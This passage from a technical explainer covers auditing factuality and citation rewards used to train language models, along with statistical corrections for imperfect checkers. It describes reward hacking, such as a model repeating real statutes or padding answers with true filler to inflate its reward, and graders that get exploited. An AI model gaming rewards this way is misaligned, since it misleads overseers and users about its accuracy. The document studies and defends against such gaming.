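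Hu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model. One had this reward throughout, and the other lost it once results on a separate set of questions stopped improving. Both copies also kept the main rewards for getting the case right. The law score below measures how well the model applies the relevant statutes:

| Training | Reward for authentic citations | Law score | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
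|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward kept throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Reward withdrawn | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

With the reward in place throughout training, the model learned to cite the same real statutes repeatedly. Before this training, an answer averaged about 1.5 faulty citations out of 3.2. If the number of faulty citations had stayed the same while the total grew to 12.5, the authentic share would have been about 0.88, so repetition alone could explain most of the rise to 0.934. The law score barely changed. Counting each statute once would prevent the model from gaining reward through repetition, but it could still cite real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

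Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, had a better standard for citations, because each training question came with the legal sections that answer it. Their reward has three parts, and an answer must pass each part to qualify for the next:

- up to 1 point for using the required format
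- 0.5 points for citing only sections that the search had supplied
- up to 1 point for citation F1, which compares the cited sections with the correct ones

They added a reward for the answer's text, based either on its similarity to a reference answer or on a judge model's verdict. On questions about Thai corporate and commercial law, citation F1 rose for all three models they trained. The largest relative gain was 90 percent, from 0.36 to 0.68. On harder questions from tax rulings, citation F1 with the similarity reward rose for two models with extra training in Thai but fell from 0.21 to 0.16 for a general one.

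One experiment left out the reward for the answer's text. Citation F1 on the corporate and commercial questions still rose by 56 percent, from 0.43 to 0.67. But GPT-4o's scores for the answers fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.548 for coverage of the reference answer and from 0.823 to 0.804 for consistency with it. This shows that a model can get much better at naming the right law without giving better answers, which an audit of citations alone would miss.

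### Keeping a separate audit

A developer can use one claim check as the reward and another as a held-out audit. The audit's results must not influence training, including when it stops, so the separate questions Hu and colleagues used to decide when to withdraw a reward would not qualify. The audit should also use a different claim extractor, claim checker and body of evidence from the reward. Otherwise it may credit the same repeated claims, accept the same false ones or have the same gaps in evidence.

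Few studies change all three. Jhaveri and colleagues changed none in their main evaluation. Chen and colleagues used a general Llama model to extract and check claims during training and VeriScore's own specialised models afterwards, but both stages relied on Google Search. They acknowledge that the model they trained may still have adapted to quirks of VeriScore, and no person checked its answers.

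A checker can also look more independent than it is. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) took its reward from probes, small classifiers that read the original model's internal activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. If Gemini also audited the results, the audit would share any errors the probes had learned from Gemini's labels. The paper reports 58 percent fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model's own first answers. The rest came from a system that detected likely errors and had the model correct them.

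Even a different checker gives only partial protection, because language models share many errors. In the example at the start of this section, training raised reported precision from 82 to 95 percent without removing any false claims. If a second checker accepts half of the false claims that the first one now wrongly accepts, it will report about 88 percent. The audit will then show a false gain of about 6 points instead of 13.

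Changing the models and the evidence also doesn't help if the audit uses the same formula as the reward. Chen and colleagues' most precise model would have passed another precision audit because its filler was true. An auditor therefore needs to count total claims, repeated claims, irrelevant claims, refusals and omissions.

A held-out audit can also lose its independence through repeated use. If a developer sees a poor result, changes the reward and retrains until the result improves, the audit has helped to select the model. The final version then needs a new audit that was not used in those decisions.

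## Estimating a change in accuracy with an imperfect audit

Even a held-out audit relies on a claim checker that makes mistakes, and those mistakes don't necessarily cancel out when an auditor compares a model before and after training. True precision is the share of claims that careful people, given the evidence, would label supported. If measured precision falls from 60 to 50 percent, true precision could have fallen by about 6 points or by more than 13, depending on which of the checker's error rates stayed the same.

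### Two corrections

In the human audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, 97 percent of the claims the checker accepted had support, and 65 percent of those it rejected lacked it. These figures are its positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). If a checker with these rates accepts 600 of 1,000 claims from an untrained model, the claims divide as follows:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
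|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 582 | 18 | 600 |
| Checker rejects | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

True precision is therefore 72.2 percent, although the audit measured 60 percent. From the table, the checker's sensitivity (se), the share of supported claims it accepts, is 582/722, or 80.6 percent. Its specificity (sp), the share of unsupported claims it rejects, is 260/278, or 93.5 percent.

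The first correction uses sensitivity and specificity. A checker accepts some supported claims and lets some unsupported ones through, so if p is true precision and m is measured precision,

m = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m − (1 − sp)) / (se + sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to correct for errors in disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The formula works only if se + sp is greater than 1, because at 1 the checker accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often.

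The second correction uses the predictive values. It adds the accepted claims that have support to the rejected claims that also have it:

p = PPV × m + (1 − NPV) × (1 − m)

Both formulas give 72.2 percent before training, since all four rates come from the same table. They disagree once measured precision falls to 50 percent:

| Rates assumed constant | Precision before | Precision after | Fall |
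|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 72.2% | 58.7% | 13.5 points |
| PPV and NPV | 72.2% | 66.0% | 6.2 points |

The first correction divides the measured fall by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.74 here, and so enlarges it. The second multiplies the measured fall by PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.62, and so shrinks it. Both effects hold for any checker that is better than chance but not perfect.

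### Error rates change with the text

When measured precision changes, sensitivity and specificity can't stay constant if PPV and NPV do. If sensitivity and specificity are the same after training, NPV, the share of rejections that are correct, has to rise from 65 to 77 percent. If PPV and NPV are the same, sensitivity has to fall from 81 to 73 percent.

Lee and colleagues prefer to hold sensitivity and specificity constant, reasoning that the same judge with the same instructions should treat true and false answers as before, even if the proportion of true ones changes. But training also changes the kinds of claims a model writes. A trained model may write more complex claims whose support is scattered across several passages, and the checker may miss more of that support. If sensitivity fell from 81 to 67 percent as a result, measured precision would drop from 60 to 50 percent with no change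 in true precision.

An evaluator's error rates can change substantially during training. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader's exploitation rate climbed steeply, while the strong grader's stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Those graders supplied the reward, so the model had more opportunity to exploit their errors than a held-out checker's. Still, an auditor can't know in advance whether a checker's error rates will stay the same.

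Using one model's error rates for another can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge model scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction.

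The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which se + sp − 1 was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the rates by about 11. When Fiedler used separate rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95 percent interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

Using the same correction for both models can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar for each. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data were consistent with the judge marking both equally well. With the shared correction, Gemma's estimated accuracy was still 8.9 points lower than the other model's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

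An auditor therefore needs people to label a fresh random sample of claims from each version of the model, ideally without knowing which version produced them. The 97 and 65 percent used above wouldn't be enough for a real comparison, because Amatya and colleagues calculated them from the pooled claims of six models, with only 50 from each.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labelled sample with a much larger number of automatic labels. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a version that in simpler notation is

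p = h + w × (a − b)

Here h is the share of the sample that people found supported, b is the share of the same sample that the checker accepted, and a is the share of all claims that the checker accepted. The weight w determines how much the automatic labels count.

Suppose a trained model makes 10,000 claims and the checker accepts 50 percent of them. People label 200 of the claims, chosen at random, and find support for 130 (65 percent). The checker accepted 96 of the same 200 (48 percent). With w at 1, the estimate is 65 + (50 − 48), or 67 percent. This is the same as adding 17 points to the checker's overall score because its score on the sample was 17 points too low. With w at 0, the checker has no influence and the estimate is 65 percent.

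The best weight depends on how well the checker's labels predict the human ones. If the labels are yes-or-no and the number of automatic labels is very large, the best weight is PPV + NPV − 1. With that weight, the formula is the same as the predictive-value correction, but the rates are estimated from that version's own claims. With the rates used above, the weight is 0.62 and the estimate is 66.2 percent.

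*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any weight chosen in advance, even if the checker is biased. The labelled claims must be a random sample of the claims under study. Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The judge model overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points. With only 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true share about as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone rarely contained it.

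The method doesn't always save work. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), judge scores explained less than 9 percent of the variation in workers' ratings, and adding them to the human labels didn't consistently reduce uncertainty.

For the untrained model, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of ±6.2 points. Using prediction-powered inference to add many automatic labels from a checker with the rates above cuts the margin to ±4.6, the same as 370 human labels would give alone. With the same 200 labels, the sensitivity and specificity correction gives ±6.7, which is worse than ignoring the checker. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbots, none was accurate enough for the corrected score to be less uncertain than human labels alone.

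Detecting a change takes more labels than estimating one score. With 200 labels from each version, prediction-powered inference would estimate the fall at 6.2 points with a margin of ±6.7, so there might have been no fall. About 800 labels from each would reduce the margin to ±3.4. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many labels are needed.

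An auditor can also label more of the claims where the checker is most often wrong. This checker is wrong about 3 percent of the claims it accepts and 35 percent of those it rejects, so people should label a larger share of the rejected ones. The calculation then has to weight each group by its share of all the claims.

### Why the prompt is the unit to resample

The margins above assume that each labelled claim comes from a different prompt. Claims from the same answer aren't independent. If a chatbot confuses two drugs, it may get the dose, the side effects and the interactions all wrong. A search that finds the wrong page can also make the checker reject several true claims at once.

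*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, which has the same form as the one that reduced nine judges to about two independent votes. If n observations come in groups of k, and r is the correlation within a group, they are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent observations. With 400 answers of 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 claims are worth about 2,900. The effect can be large in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, which were worth about 1,716 independent ones. Treating them all as independent made the confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow.

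Having people label one claim from each of 200 answers is therefore more informative than having them label ten claims from each of 20. Extra claims from the same answer still add some information, and they take less time to label because the labeller has already read the answer and its evidence.

To estimate uncertainty in the change, an auditor can resample whole prompts, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

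1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original audit. Some prompts will appear twice and others not at all. If only some prompts have human labels, draw from the labelled and unlabelled groups separately.
2. For each prompt drawn, take both answers, from before and after training, with all their claims and labels.
3. Recalculate the corrected precision of each version and the difference between them.
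4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval.

Keeping the two answers together usually narrows the interval, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference as

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2cs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and c is their correlation across prompts. If both standard errors are 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points with no correlation and 3.0 with a correlation of 0.5.

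Resampling prompts can't show how much the result would vary if the developer trained the model again. Measuring that variation requires several training runs, which were too expensive for most of the studies described earlier.

### Easy and hard prompts

Pooling claims from easy and hard prompts can hide a loss of accuracy, even with a perfect checker. In this example, the audit covers 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and training triples the length of the answers to the easy ones:

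| Prompts | Supported before | Supported after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 2,640 of 3,000 (88%) |
| Hard | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |
| All | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 3,200 of 4,000 (80%) |

Precision falls on both kinds of prompt but rises overall, because three quarters of the claims now come from easy prompts, up from half. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided a related form of it by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

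Giving each answer equal weight, as FActScore does, solves the problem in the table. If the answers within each group are alike, the average falls from 75 to 72 percent. But refusals can bring the problem back. If the trained model refused half of the hard prompts and the auditor left those out, the average would be 77 percent. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on prompts that both answered and reporting the refusals separately.

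### What to report

A single precision score leaves out too much to show what training did. A report on a trained model should give these figures for both versions:

| Figure | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| False-claim count per answer, without duplicates and with "not found" claims listed separately | Overlooking extra errors in longer answers when the error rate is steady |
| Precision, before and after correction, with a confidence interval | Mistaking added length, checker errors or chance for a change in accuracy |
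| Claims per answer | Rewarding a model for writing very little or adding filler |
| Omissions, counted against a fixed list of necessary facts | Rewarding a model for leaving out important but difficult points |
| Refusals, as a share of all prompts | Comparing one version's easy prompts with the other's full set |
| Severity of each error | Missing a change from harmless errors to dangerous ones |
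| Evidence source and its date | Mistaking gaps or outdated guidance in the source for errors in the text |
| Judge scores on the same prompts | Mistaking a difference between prompts for a disagreement between judge and audit |

The judge scores should come from the training judge and at least one judge not used in training. Fiedler also recommends reporting the checker's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the two models' rates differ.

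Some conclusions hold whichever correction is right. If answers grew from 20 to 30 claims during training while measured precision fell from 60 to 50 percent, the number of unsupported claims per answer would rise from about 5.6 to 10.2 with constant predictive values, or to 12.4 with constant sensitivity and specificity. It would rise to 8.3 even if true precision hadn't changed. The auditor could therefore report that answers contained more unsupported claims on average, without knowing how far precision had fallen or whether it had fallen at all.
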